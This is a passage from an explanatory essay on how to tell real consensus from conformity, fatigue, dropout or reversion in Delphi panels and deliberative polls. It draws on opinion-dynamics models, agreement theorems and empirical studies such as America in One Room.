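Small steps may also mean that people have stopped listening. Hegselmann and Krause give an example with two people, one of whom never changes their opinion. In round t, starting with round 2, the other person gives that fixed opinion a weight of 1/t, so they become harder to move over time but still move all the way to it eventually. If the weight is 1/t² instead, they move only halfway. With opinions that start 100 points apart, the step in round 20 is 0.26 points in the first case and 0.13 in the second. Both would pass any ordinary stability test, but the first pair is heading for full agreement and the second will stay 50 points apart.

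In another variant, by Friedkin and Johnsen, people keep some attachment to their opening view in every round, so a group can settle while its members still disagree. Hegselmann and Krause cite a group of four who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under DeGroot's rule with the same weights, all four would have ended at 75, because the third person listens to nobody.

### When people ignore distant opinions

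Hegselmann and Krause's own model drops the fixed weights. Each person averages only the opinions within a certain distance of their own, called the confidence bound. In their simulations, 625 people start with random opinions between 0 and 1. A bound of 0.01 leaves 38 different opinions, a bound of 0.15 leaves two camps, and a bound of 0.25 produces consensus. All three runs settle in fewer than 15 rounds.

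The camps form because people at the extremes have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards and bunch together. The bunches then pull in people from sparser areas nearby, until a gap wider than the confidence bound opens in the middle. In this model such a gap never closes, so more rounds are pointless.

Before the split, though, a lack of movement can mislead. In a run with 50 evenly spaced opinions and a bound of 0.2, people in the centre didn't move in the first round because the opinions they could hear on either side balanced out. They moved last and made the biggest jumps. An organiser who checked them early on would have found stable answers. The bound on the distance left fails here because a person's steps can start small and then grow.

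Later work makes the model even less predictable. According to *A quadratic lower bound for the convergence rate* (2014), every group's opinions stop changing after a finite number of rounds, but in the worst case that number grows at least with the square of the group's size. *On the Convergence Properties of Social Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (2019) adds a social network, so people hear only their contacts. Opinions can then take arbitrarily long to settle, and in the slowest cases groups that had been out of each other's range merge along the way. Hegselmann's *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023) found that as the bound widens, the transitions from many camps to two and then to one are chaotic, not smooth as they had seemed, and a slightly wider bound doesn't always bring a group closer to consensus.

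It is an open question how well either model fits an expert panel, and the answer affects what an organiser should do about a split. More rounds will help if panellists are slowly averaging their answers with those of the other side, but not if they now disregard the other side. To find out which is happening, the organiser could ask them whether the other side's answers influenced their own.

### When people treat estimates as evidence

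The people in these models move towards a colleague's estimate without asking where it came from. A more careful reasoner would ask what the colleague must have seen to reach it. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who do this perfectly must have equal estimates, even if they rely on different evidence, provided that they share a prior and their current estimates are common knowledge. Their prior is the set of probabilities they would assign before either gets any private evidence. Their estimates are common knowledge if each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

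Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out treating every bias as equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, one exchange may not be enough, but they will keep revising until their estimates match.

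Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that such an exchange ends after finitely many steps if each person could have received only finitely many different pieces of evidence. Each announcement either rules out some possibility or changes nothing, and the number of possibilities is finite. When no further announcement would rule anything out, the estimates are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

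A process that ends after finitely many steps can still take a great many, and it may show no visible change until the last one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a related puzzle, in which several diners have sauce on their faces and can see everyone's face but their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy ones wipe their faces. If three are messy, nobody moves at the first two rings, and all three wipe their faces at the third. Each of them sees two messy faces and knows that, if those were the only ones, their owners would have wiped them at the second ring. When nobody does, each of the three learns that their own face is messy too.

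#### Two people who repeat themselves and then agree

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of steps before they suddenly agree. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), gives an example that, scaled up to whole numbers, has 3,280 equally likely cases arranged in a table. A statement is true in some cases and false in the rest. Alice and Bob both know the whole table, but Alice learns only which row the real case is in, and Bob learns only which column.

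| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 27 true, 9 false | | | | |
| **Row 2** | | 27 true | 9 false | | |
| **Row 3** | 72 false | 216 true | | | |
| **Row 4** | | | 3 true | | 1 false |
| **Row 5** | | 729 false | | 2,187 true | |

The real case is in row 1 and column 1. They take turns to announce the probability that the statement is true.

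1. Alice says 3/4, because the statement is true in 27 of the 36 cases in her row. Every other row also gives 3/4, so Bob learns nothing.
2. Bob says 1/4, because it is true in 27 of the 108 cases in his column. In column 4 he would have said 1 and in column 5 he would have said 0, so Alice rules those out.
3. Alice says 3/4 again. With columns 4 and 5 gone, she would have been certain in row 4 or row 5, so Bob rules those out.
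4. Bob says 1/4 again. He would now have been certain in column 2 or column 3, so Alice knows he is in column 1.
5. Alice says 3/4 a third time. In row 3 she would now have said 0, and row 2 has no cases in column 1, so Bob knows she is in row 1.
6. Bob says 3/4.

After the fourth announcement, each person has given the same answer twice, so a stability test would record a settled disagreement of 50 points. Two announcements later, they agree. In another example, the two people agree on 1/4 for four consecutive announcements and then both move to 3/4, so even agreement and stability together don't guarantee a fixed point.

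Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite sequence of estimates could begin a conversation between two perfectly rational people, as long as neither contradicts a claim of certainty. So no rule based only on the announced numbers can guarantee that two such people have finished revising their estimates.

#### Agreeing on less than they know

Alice and Bob could have reached 3/4 at once by saying which row and column they were in. In other cases, exchanging estimates never gets as far as exchanging evidence would. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give an example that amounts to two people each tossing a fair coin in private and estimating the probability that the results differ. Both say 1/2, whatever they saw. They agree immediately and never have a reason to change their estimates, but they would have known the answer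 if they had shown each other their coins.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis note that such cases are rare. If the probabilities in a problem are picked at random, an exact estimate almost always reveals what the speaker saw, and one exchange is as good as pooling the evidence. This is less reassuring for a Delphi panel, because a rating of 4 on a five-point scale reveals very little.

Frongillo and colleagues found a condition under which people who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their evidence. Roughly, each person's evidence has to be less informative to someone who already has the other's. Two economists who have read overlapping reports may well meet this condition, but the coin tossers don't, because neither result is informative without the other. Organisers who recruit specialists because each holds a different piece of the problem have more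 cause to worry that the condition fails, which is a good argument for sending panellists each other's reasons along with the ratings.

#### How many messages it takes

Since the number of steps can be so large, it might seem that people who know a lot would need an impossibly long conversation. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved otherwise. For two people with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need to exchange at most

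1 / (δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. Coming within 25 percentage points with a probability of 3/4 takes at most 64 messages, and coming within 10 points with a probability of 90% takes at most 1,000. The proof follows the square of their estimates, averaged over all possible cases. Every message they send while they still disagree too much raises this average by more than δε², and it can't exceed 1.

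Aaronson also constructed cases in which two people who simply announce their estimates need nearly 1/ε² messages. Each message resolves one disagreement and creates another of the same size, so the gap stays constant until almost the end and can't be used to judge how many messages remain. A different way of exchanging information settles some of these cases in two messages. His limit covers only the time until they first come close to agreeing. He notes that in contrived cases they could nearly agree for many steps and then disagree sharply at the next.

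The limit also depends on what people tell each other. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who announce which action they think is best instead of a probability, which is closer to how a panel votes on recommendations. They can need an arbitrarily large amount of communication, even on problems that a short conversation of another kind would solve.

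### What real groups lack

Real panellists don't reason like Alice and Bob. Alice can draw the right conclusion from a repeated 1/4 only if she knows every observation Bob might have made and what he would have said in each case, and is sure that he reasons without error. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Delphi panellists have even less information, because they usually can't tell who gave which answer.

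The assumption of a common prior is the most disputed. Its defenders argue that people who have had exactly the same information have no rational basis for believing different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a possible reply, that this just restates the assumption. Aaronson is more sympathetic to the assumption. If two people's priors differ because of their upbringing or genes, he asks, how much confidence should either place in an opinion they would have rejected had they been born different? That is a fair reason for humility, but it doesn't show how much either person should change their opinion.

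For value questions, the most useful guide is Aumann's comment on the Delphi method that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense if they are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ "innately". When a clinician and a patient disagree about how many people will walk out of a hospital, each one's estimate is evidence about the same number. When they disagree about how much a patient's freedom should count against a nurse's safety, the patient's answer is evidence for the clinician only if the clinician thinks there is a correct weight and that the patient may have noticed something about it. A clinician who doesn't think so can know exactly what the patient believes, reason perfectly, and still not change their mind, and the theorems give no limit on how long the disagreement will last. If their answers do get closer over several rounds, they may just be averaging,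 and the result will then favour whichever of them is less willing to change their answer.

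## Checking that agreement is not conformity, fatigue or dropout

A panel can meet its stopping rule because its members considered each other's reasons and came to share a view, or because some members went along with the majority, got tired of the questionnaire or dropped out. The final percentages may be the same in each case, so the organiser has to look for the cause in other data.

### Following the majority

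*Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) examines how seeing the group's votes affects panellists' votes in the next round. The team ran five separate Delphi studies on schizophrenia, one each for psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, occupational therapists and social workers. The 628 experts who finished judged whether each of 160 to 184 categories, such as attention, was relevant to assessing or treating patients. In round three they saw, for each category, their own earlier answer and the percentage of their panel that had called it relevant.

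Only 11% of the answers changed. If at least 75% of the panel had called a category relevant, that share usually rose in the next round, and if fewer had, it usually fell. The odds of a rise were about 15 times higher at or above 75% than below it. Random changes of mind can't explain the rises, because they would tend to shrink a large majority, which more people can leave than join.

Barrios and colleagues seem to have treated any category below 75% as one the group had rejected. In those categories, 13.7% of answers changed to match what the paper calls the group's opinion, and 6.2% changed to contradict it. On that reading, about twice as many answers went from "relevant" to "not relevant" as the other way. The figures would seem to contradict the main finding if the group's opinion meant the majority's, but it cannot mean that, because they imply that only 46% of answers matched it to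 begin with.

A threshold can help create the consensus it is used to measure. With a threshold of 75%, an item that starts at 78% will tend to pass by a growing margin, and one that starts at 72% will tend to fall further behind, although on a panel of 30 they start only about two votes apart. Barrios and colleagues recommend a 75% threshold because answers change differently above and below it. That seems a better reason to avoid that threshold, or at least to publish the votes from before the feedback.

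The study has two weaknesses. Every expert received feedback, so there is no comparison group. The researchers had also asked the experts to keep the final list as short as possible, and some may have dropped poorly supported categories for that reason. The instruction could explain why support for some categories fell below 75%, but not why support for others rose above it.

A vote can also tell panellists something they didn't know. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, asked patients and health professionals why they had changed their scores in three surveys. The surveys were about which outcomes researchers should measure in every trial of treatments for anal, stomach or prostate cancer. Of the 2,068 reasons the researchers could classify, 23% were that the person had had time to reflect, and 21% involved seeing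 the question from someone else's point of view. In 291 cases (14%), people said other participants' scores had influenced them, and 103 of these mentioned the patients' scores. A surgeon who takes a side effect more seriously after seeing how highly patients rate it has a good reason to follow their votes.

These figures probably understate conformity, since "I had time to reflect" is a more flattering reason than "I saw that I was outnumbered". Many people gave no reason. In the stomach cancer survey, only 29% of those eligible gave one.

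### Whether people notice that they have changed their minds

People are often wrong about whether their views have changed, let alone why. At two Finnish mini-publics, one on nuclear power in 2006 with 135 participants and one on immigration in 2012 with 207, researchers asked participants the same policy questions before and after the discussions, and also asked whether their position had changed. Most said it hadn't (78% on nuclear power and 72% on immigration).

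These reports corresponded poorly to the actual changes. Saying that one's position had changed correlated only weakly with switching sides on the policy questions (0.19 for nuclear power and 0.24 for immigration). It correlated negatively with moving towards an extreme (−0.32 and −0.20), so people whose views had hardened were less likely to report a change. Part of the mismatch may be noise, because people often answer the same question slightly differently on another day without having reconsidered it.

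"I have made up my mind" is therefore a weak reason to end a deliberation. Someone who didn't notice their last change of view is poorly placed to predict whether they will change it again. Asking the original questions again and comparing the new answers with the old ones is safer.

### Statistics that are meant to rule out conformity

*Development and consensus-based validation of a comprehensive population survey instrument* (Baron, Batsios and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish opinions that had genuinely stabilised from social compliance. Twenty-six experts from German fire brigades, aid organisations, the army, churches, local government and universities chose the questions for KOMPAKT112, a survey of how well residents are prepared for a crisis. Their average agreement rose from 79% to 91% over three rounds. The researchers calculated Kendall's W, which measures how similarly panellists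 rank the items, for each of the survey's 14 blocks. They counted opinions as stabilised if W was statistically significant and had not fallen between the first and last rounds. W rose in 11 blocks, and the researchers concluded that the experts had genuinely formed their opinions.

A high W doesn't show that the experts were persuaded, because W measures only how alike their rankings are, and compliance also makes rankings more alike. Before the second round, the experts saw the group's median rating of every item. If all 26 had simply copied those medians, their rankings would have become identical and W would have been high.

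Between rounds, the researchers also deleted or reworded many items with low support, and the pool shrank from 183 items to 103. Average agreement could therefore have risen even if nobody had changed a rating. Opinions in the three blocks where W fell had not stabilised by the researchers' own criterion, but the researchers explained the falls as typical of a late stage of consensus. The block on cooperation between the army and civilian authorities had the highest final W, 0.41, but it had shrunk from ten items to three, and military and church panellists were split on one of those.

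In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) use a different statistic and, more importantly, a control group. They analysed two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with the technology company Meta, one on the metaverse in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. They reason that if people merely drift towards the average, they should stay in the same order, with the keenest supporters still the keenest. If arguments persuade them, some should overtake others. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of all pairs of participants who keep their order minus the share who swap, so it is 1 if nobody overtakes anybody.

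Tau was lower among people who had deliberated than among people who had only filled in the two questionnaires, on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. The difference was small. In 2022, the median was 0.248 with deliberation and 0.296 without, so most of the reshuffling happened without discussion.

Even the extra reshuffling could come from conformity, because the participants talked in hundreds of separate online rooms. If everyone moves halfway towards their own room's average, a person at 6 in a room that averages 3 ends at 4.5. A person at 5 in a room that averages 8 ends at 6.5, so the two swap places even though both only conformed.

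In 2022, people in the control group, who neither read briefing papers nor talked to anyone, still gave less varied answers the second time on nearly every question. Their median fall in variance was 6.8%, compared with 4.0% among those who deliberated. When answers narrow between rounds of a Delphi process, some of the narrowing therefore probably comes from asking the same people twice.

Goyal and colleagues also studied an earlier American event with 617 participants, using a language model to rate 6,232 statements from the discussions. Opinion moved further towards a proposal in rooms where the statements supported it more, even among people who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes, but not when they introduced new ideas. This fits persuasion somewhat better than people simply siding with the majority, though a vivid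 anecdote can persuade people without being good evidence. The briefing materials may have shaped both what people said and how their views changed.

To tell persuasion from conformity, an organiser needs some panellists to answer again without seeing the votes. The organiser could randomly divide the panel into three groups, where one sees nothing new, one sees the written reasons, and one sees both the reasons and the votes. If the group that sees the votes moves much further towards the majority than the group that sees only the reasons, the head count is probably changing answers. Barrios and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reasons changed fewer minds than statistics did. A panel of 30 would leave only ten people in each group, which is enough to detect only a very large effect. A smaller panel can at least publish how much its members agreed before any feedback, alongside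 how much they agreed at the end.

### Panellists who get tired

Long questionnaires encourage satisficing, which means giving an answer good enough to get past a question instead of working out the best one. Schifano and Niederberger describe several forms it could take in a Delphi. Panellists may choose the middle of the scale, pick the first option or skip items. They may also agree with the majority to end the survey, in which case fatigue directly produces consensus.

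In the reviewed studies, first-round questionnaires with closed questions had 61 items on average. The schizophrenia panels had at least 160, and the researchers expected each round to take about 15 minutes, which is less than six seconds per item. Some of the experts who moved towards a strong majority may just have been trying to get through the list.

Organisers can check for fatigue by looking at how long panellists took, whether they gave the same answer to every item on a page, and whether they stopped writing comments. They can also show the items to each panellist in a different random order. If the same item gets more agreement when it appears near the end, fatigue is a likely reason. Only 7 of the 287 studies reported randomising any of the content.

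### Panellists who leave

Agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind if people who disagree are more likely to drop out. Suppose 35 of 50 panellists agree with an item that needs 80% agreement to pass. Before the next round, eight who disagree and two who agree drop out, and everyone else repeats their answer. Agreement rises from 70% to 82.5% (33 of 40), and the item passes.

| | Agree | Disagree | Agreement |
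|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1, all 50 panellists** | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| **Round 2, the 40 who stayed** | 33 | 7 | 82.5% |
| **Round 1, only the 40 who stayed** | 33 | 7 | 82.5% |
| **Round 2, with the last answers of the 10 who left** | 35 | 15 | 70% |

The item seems to have gained 12.5 points and passed the threshold. Recalculating both rounds for only the people who completed both shows that their agreement didn't change. But it was 82.5% in both rounds, which is above the threshold, so this check alone doesn't show that the item passed only because people dropped out. The organiser should also add back the last known answers of those who dropped out, which returns this item to 70%, below the threshold.

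The rule for expert panels set out earlier would count this item as consensus, because it tests stability only among people who answered both times. The rule should also require that an item still meet the threshold when the last answers of people who dropped out are included. An item that fails this condition could be recorded as provisional agreement.

Losing ten people out of 50 is ordinary. Schifano and Niederberger found that, among the studies whose panels didn't grow, the final panel was on average 19% smaller than the first. They also quote other researchers who suspect that people with minority opinions are the ones who drop out. Uneven losses between groups can also matter. In the anal cancer survey, 26% of the patients but only 15% of the professionals left after the first round, so the professionals had more weight in the second.

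Some organisers make dropout worse by inviting only those who answered the previous round, so that one missed deadline excludes a panellist for good. *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey* (Boel, Navarro-Compan and colleagues, 2021) compared this with inviting everyone to every round. The response rate was higher when everyone was invited, 61% against 46%, but the final outcome was similar. So dropout doesn't always distort a result, but an organiser can find out only by doing the recalculation.

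### Groups that become more extreme

Group polarization is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking to each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two main reasons: a like-minded group hears mostly arguments for its own side, and members who want the others' approval adjust their views to match. Such a group can easily pass tests of agreement and stability, because its members move in the same direction and then stay there.

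Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization. About half reported that polarization increased, and half that it decreased.

In one of the larger experiments, nearly 3,000 people in 19 American cities spent a day in June 2010 discussing the federal budget. The organisers seated them at random, usually about ten to a table, so some liberals sat mostly with liberals and others mostly with conservatives. Each table had a trained moderator, and both liberal and conservative organisations had helped to prepare the reading material. *Measuring and Modeling Persuasion within Small Groups* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2018) found that people moved towards the politics of their table. But liberals at liberal tables and conservatives at conservative tables showed no sign of the accelerating shift that the researchers expected from polarization.

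This is weaker evidence against Sunstein than it sounds, because the test checks only for an extra pull on people surrounded by their own side. Even without that extra pull, a conservative would tend to end up further right at a conservative table than at a liberal one, so a like-minded table could still have become more extreme.

Esterling and colleagues also argue that conformity can't explain the movement, because people filled in the final survey privately. Privacy removes the fear of disapproval, but people can still assume that a majority knows better. The schizophrenia Delphi panels also voted privately and still moved towards strong majorities.

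A common reply to Sunstein is that moderators and balanced materials limit polarization. The budget event had both, but no tables without them for comparison. It may also have attracted people who enjoy constructive discussion, and their decisions had no direct consequences. A Finnish experiment gives more direct support. Small groups with a facilitator and discussion rules polarized less than groups with neither.

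Organisers can check for polarization by comparing each group's average before and after the discussion. If left-leaning groups move further left and right-leaning groups move further right, the overall average may hardly change, but individual results will depend heavily on who sat with whom.

### Asking different people the same question

The most direct check is to repeat the process with other people, though this is expensive. An easier approximation is to draw many smaller samples from a large panel and see how often they give the same results. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* did this with three international surveys about how researchers should report clinical trials. Samples needed 60 to 80 people to reach a replicability of at least 80%. Within subgroups, such as a single profession, samples of 20 to 30 reached only 64% to 77%. The median final panel in Schifano and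 Niederberger's review had 26 members, so many published lists of recommendations would probably look somewhat different if the organisers had invited other experts.

Separate panels might differ even more than these samples did, because everyone sampled had taken part in the same surveys and received feedback from them. Suppose 75% of all experts would call an item relevant. One panel of 26 could easily start with 18 votes for it (69%) and another with 21 (81%). If feedback works as it seemed to in the schizophrenia studies, support would then tend to fall in the first panel and rise in the second, and a chance difference of three votes would lead to opposite recommendations.

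An organiser with 60 experts could test for this by running two panels of 30, each of which sees only its own feedback. An item that passes in both panels is less likely to have passed because of an early lead. The panels should also differ in background, unlike Dalkey and Rourke's two groups of students.

Among mini-publics, the 2010 budget event comes closest to a repeated trial, because its 339 tables were in effect small parallel groups that answered the same six questions after reading the same material. Esterling and colleagues found that changes of view on the same proposal clustered by table, even after allowing for ideology. If the material alone had changed people's minds, their changes would have been no more similar within tables than between them. A different seating plan would have given many tables different results. Such differences largely cancel out over 339 tables, but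 a citizens' panel of ten or twenty people is more like a single table.

The researchers found the same pattern of influence in data from a 2007 event on health care in California. That supports their account of how people at a table affect each other, but the Californians were answering different questions, so the data don't show whether a second assembly would have reached the same verdict on the budget.

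Organisers of a large mini-public can at least publish each room's results. If the rooms' final results differ by more than chance would explain, 300 participants provide less information than 300 people who decided separately, and the usual margin of error is too narrow.

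## Stopping at a fixed time, as deliberative polls do

A deliberative poll ends on schedule, and its organisers present the answers from the last day as the public's considered judgment, whether or not opinions have stopped changing. In a few cases, researchers have questioned the same people again months later, which gives some idea of how much such a judgment is worth.

### The procedure

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the usual steps.

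1. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.
2. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire before seeing any of the materials. Where possible, a control group answers it too.
3. The sample meets, usually over a long weekend. The organisers assign people at random to the small discussion groups.
4. Each small group agrees on the questions that its members will put to the experts in front of everyone.
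5. Just before leaving, the participants answer the same questionnaire again in confidence. The control group, which has had no materials or discussions, does so at about the same time.

Participants in a deliberative poll never have to agree on anything. Citizens' juries, by contrast, try to reach a consensus among about two dozen people, and citizens' assemblies meet over several weekends to produce a joint recommendation. Fishkin and colleagues prefer separate, confidential answers because these free people from pressure to conform. Even with private voting, however, the schizophrenia panels moved towards strong majorities.

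Discussion appears to change opinions more than reading does. In polls where researchers tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. If discussion causes most of the change, the result may well depend on how much people discuss, but no step in the procedure checks whether they have discussed enough.

### America in One Room

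From 19 to 22 September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met at a hotel in Dallas for an event called America in One Room, and 523 completed it. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them along with a control group. According to Participedia, 1,101 controls answered the first questionnaire, and 844 of them answered the second.

The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Group discussions alternated with expert sessions. Each lasted 90 minutes, so an issue with one of each got three hours. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

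The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and most people in each party who took a side were on the same side as their party's extremes. By Sunday, the two parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26. Opinion shifted by as much as 40 percentage points among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans, while the control group's opinions hardly changed.

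In July 2020, about ten months later, the researchers asked both groups the questions again. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) turn each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* The table below shows participants' average scores. The last column is the change that remained in July divided by the change over the weekend.

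| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later | Change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| **Overall** | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

About a third of the overall change lasted, but much less of it lasted on foreign policy, where people had moved a full point. Health care looks like an exception, but people had moved only a quarter of a point there. The overall score also understates how much people moved over the weekend, because conservatives who moved left and liberals who moved right partly cancelled each other out.

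Even the surviving third may not be an effect of the weekend. To isolate the effect of deliberating, the researchers compared the participants' change over the ten months with the control group's, and found that the long-term effects "appear to wash out". This is not surprising for the overall score, because a shift of 0.09 is so small that, by a rough estimate, it would be hard to distinguish from chance even if the controls hadn't moved. On immigration, the remaining shift is about six times its standard error (the usual measure of sampling noise), so if it washed out too, the controls must also have moved left without deliberating. The pandemic and the start of a presidential campaign during those months could easily have moved them.

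Fishkin and colleagues argue that the event changed participants' behaviour for longer than it changed their opinions. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. The researchers attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and had more confidence in their political views.

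That probably overstates the event's effect. The participants were already 0.33 points more liberal than the controls on the ten-point score before it began, and they were willing to spend a weekend talking about politics. The researchers tried to allow for such differences by predicting each participant's vote from their answers before the event, and those near the middle of the scale still favoured Biden more than predicted. But the researchers estimated that changes of opinion over the weekend raised the chance of intending to vote for him by only about 2 percentage points.

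### Whether it matters that people change back

Fishkin and colleagues don't see reversion as an objection to using a deliberative poll for public consultation. The aim is to learn what people think while the issues are fresh and they have just faced the competing arguments. Afterwards, their memories fade, they return to their usual friends and media, and they receive new and perhaps one-sided information. On this view, a poll's result, like a jury's verdict, keeps its force even if the participants later forget the evidence.

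But unlike a verdict, which settles one case, many policies need support for years. If even the people who heard the arguments have dropped a proposal within ten months, a government that adopts it will soon have to defend it to a public that mostly never heard those arguments. Opinions that shift far in three days and then mostly revert may also have been less considered than they seemed. Fishkin and colleagues accept part of this, since they say reversion is a problem for anyone who hopes such events will make society as a whole more deliberative.

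Their defence works best when a decision follows quickly and is hard to reverse. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The final session ended on 15 October. A week later, President Moon Jae-in accepted the result and announced that construction would resume (Jang, 2017). For a tax or an immigration rule that the next parliament can repeal, it matters more whether opinions last.

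It also matters why people changed back. If they forgot the arguments, their answers on the last day are still better informed. If they thought further and found the arguments weak, their later answers deserve more weight, and the event stopped too soon.

An organiser could test whether participants forgot the arguments or reconsidered them by sending the briefing materials again to a random half just before the follow-up survey. Suppose support for a proposal rose from 40% to 60% over the weekend, then fell to 45% among those who weren't sent the materials again. If support is near 60% in the other half, the first group had probably forgotten the arguments. If it is 45% in both halves, participants more likely reconsidered, though the mood in the room may also have influenced their answers at the weekend, and rereading wouldn't recreate it. The organiser should therefore also ask what participants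 now think of the arguments that had seemed strongest, and not just whether they have changed their minds, because people often don't notice when they have.

Participants in America in One Room moved left on immigration and foreign policy and right on the economy, but by July they had moved most of the way back on all three. New events would be more likely to push opinions somewhere new than to return each of them to roughly where it started. The pattern fits forgetting, or the influence of old habits and company, better than reconsideration.

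#### Kaposvár a year later

A Hungarian follow-up study suggests that forgetting facts isn't the whole explanation. In June 2008, 108 residents of the Kaposvár district spent a weekend discussing unemployment and the European Union. *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event* (Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer, 2015) reports an August 2009 follow-up survey of 90 of these participants and 96 people who had been interested in the event but hadn't come.

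The share of participants who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38% to 17% over the weekend, but was 43% a year later. The share who wanted benefits for everyone in need rose from 53% to 80%, then fell to 59%. Participants still remembered some of what they had learned about topics such as who qualifies for welfare, but those who had learned more had not changed their opinions more. Someone can also remember the welfare rules but forget the argument that changed their mind.

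Several of the results look different when compared with the control group. Support for higher government spending, even if it meant higher taxes, rose from 28% to 34% over the weekend and had reached 42% a year later, but it also rose among the controls, so the increase is not clear evidence of a lasting effect. Participants' support for an open market rose and then fell back close to where it began. The controls turned against an open market over the same period, so the event may have kept participants from doing the same during the financial crisis.

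Lengyel and colleagues credit the event with a lasting effect on two of 20 opinions, one about the open market and the other about the share of tax revenue that the EU should distribute. Participants' preferred share rose from 10% to 23% and then fell to 19%, while the control group's hardly changed. One or both effects may be due to chance, because the researchers counted changes as significant at the 10% level, and about two of 20 questions would pass that test by chance.

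### Follow-ups in which more of the change lasted

A citizens' panel in Edmonton, Canada, spent 42 hours over six Saturdays in late 2012 on the city's energy and climate policy. Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018), in *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, surveyed the members beforehand, on the last day and six months later. Average support for promoting renewable energy, on a four-point scale, fell from 3.69 beforehand to 3.40 on the last day and was 3.37 six months later. Support for energy-efficient travel, such as public transport and cycling, fell from 3.57 to 3.29 and then to 3.22. Opinions on the other three policies didn't change significantly.

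These changes probably lasted because nothing at home discouraged them. The panellists had started out more supportive than other residents, whose support in a poll at the time of the follow-up averaged 3.26 for renewable energy and 3.27 for travel. Boulianne and colleagues point out that returning to their usual company would have reinforced the panellists' new caution. In Dallas, by contrast, many people had moved away from their party's position and went home to an election campaign that encouraged them to move back.

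The Edmonton study had no control group at the start, so support for these policies may have fallen across the whole city. Some decline was also likely without deliberation, because people who start near the top of a scale have little room to move except down.

A more direct comparison with Dallas comes from a second American event with the same name, which the organisers ran online in June 2023. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room*, it covered voting, elections, campaign finance, the Supreme Court and civic education. The organisers surveyed the participants and a control group again about three months later. The follow-up summary, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, includes these results:

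| Position | Before | Just after | Three months later | Change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the vote to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Don't let party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls or the count | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
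| Make each state's chief election officer non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |

All five changes were still significant compared with the control group's. The participants kept between 43% and all of each change, compared with a third of the overall change in Dallas. But three months is much shorter than ten, and the summary covers only voting and elections, so the organisers may have chosen the subject on which opinions lasted best.

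More recent evidence is consistent with this but inconclusive. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu followed more than 400 young Americans who deliberated in July 2024. Surveys before and after that year's election found some persistent changes of opinion, along with a stronger commitment to bipartisan energy policy. Votebeat (2025) reported that partisan voters at a June 2025 event in Philadelphia again changed their views on election law after talking to each other and questioning experts. Immediate shifts on that subject have now appeared in more than one sample, and a later survey of the Pennsylvanians could show whether lasting shifts do too.

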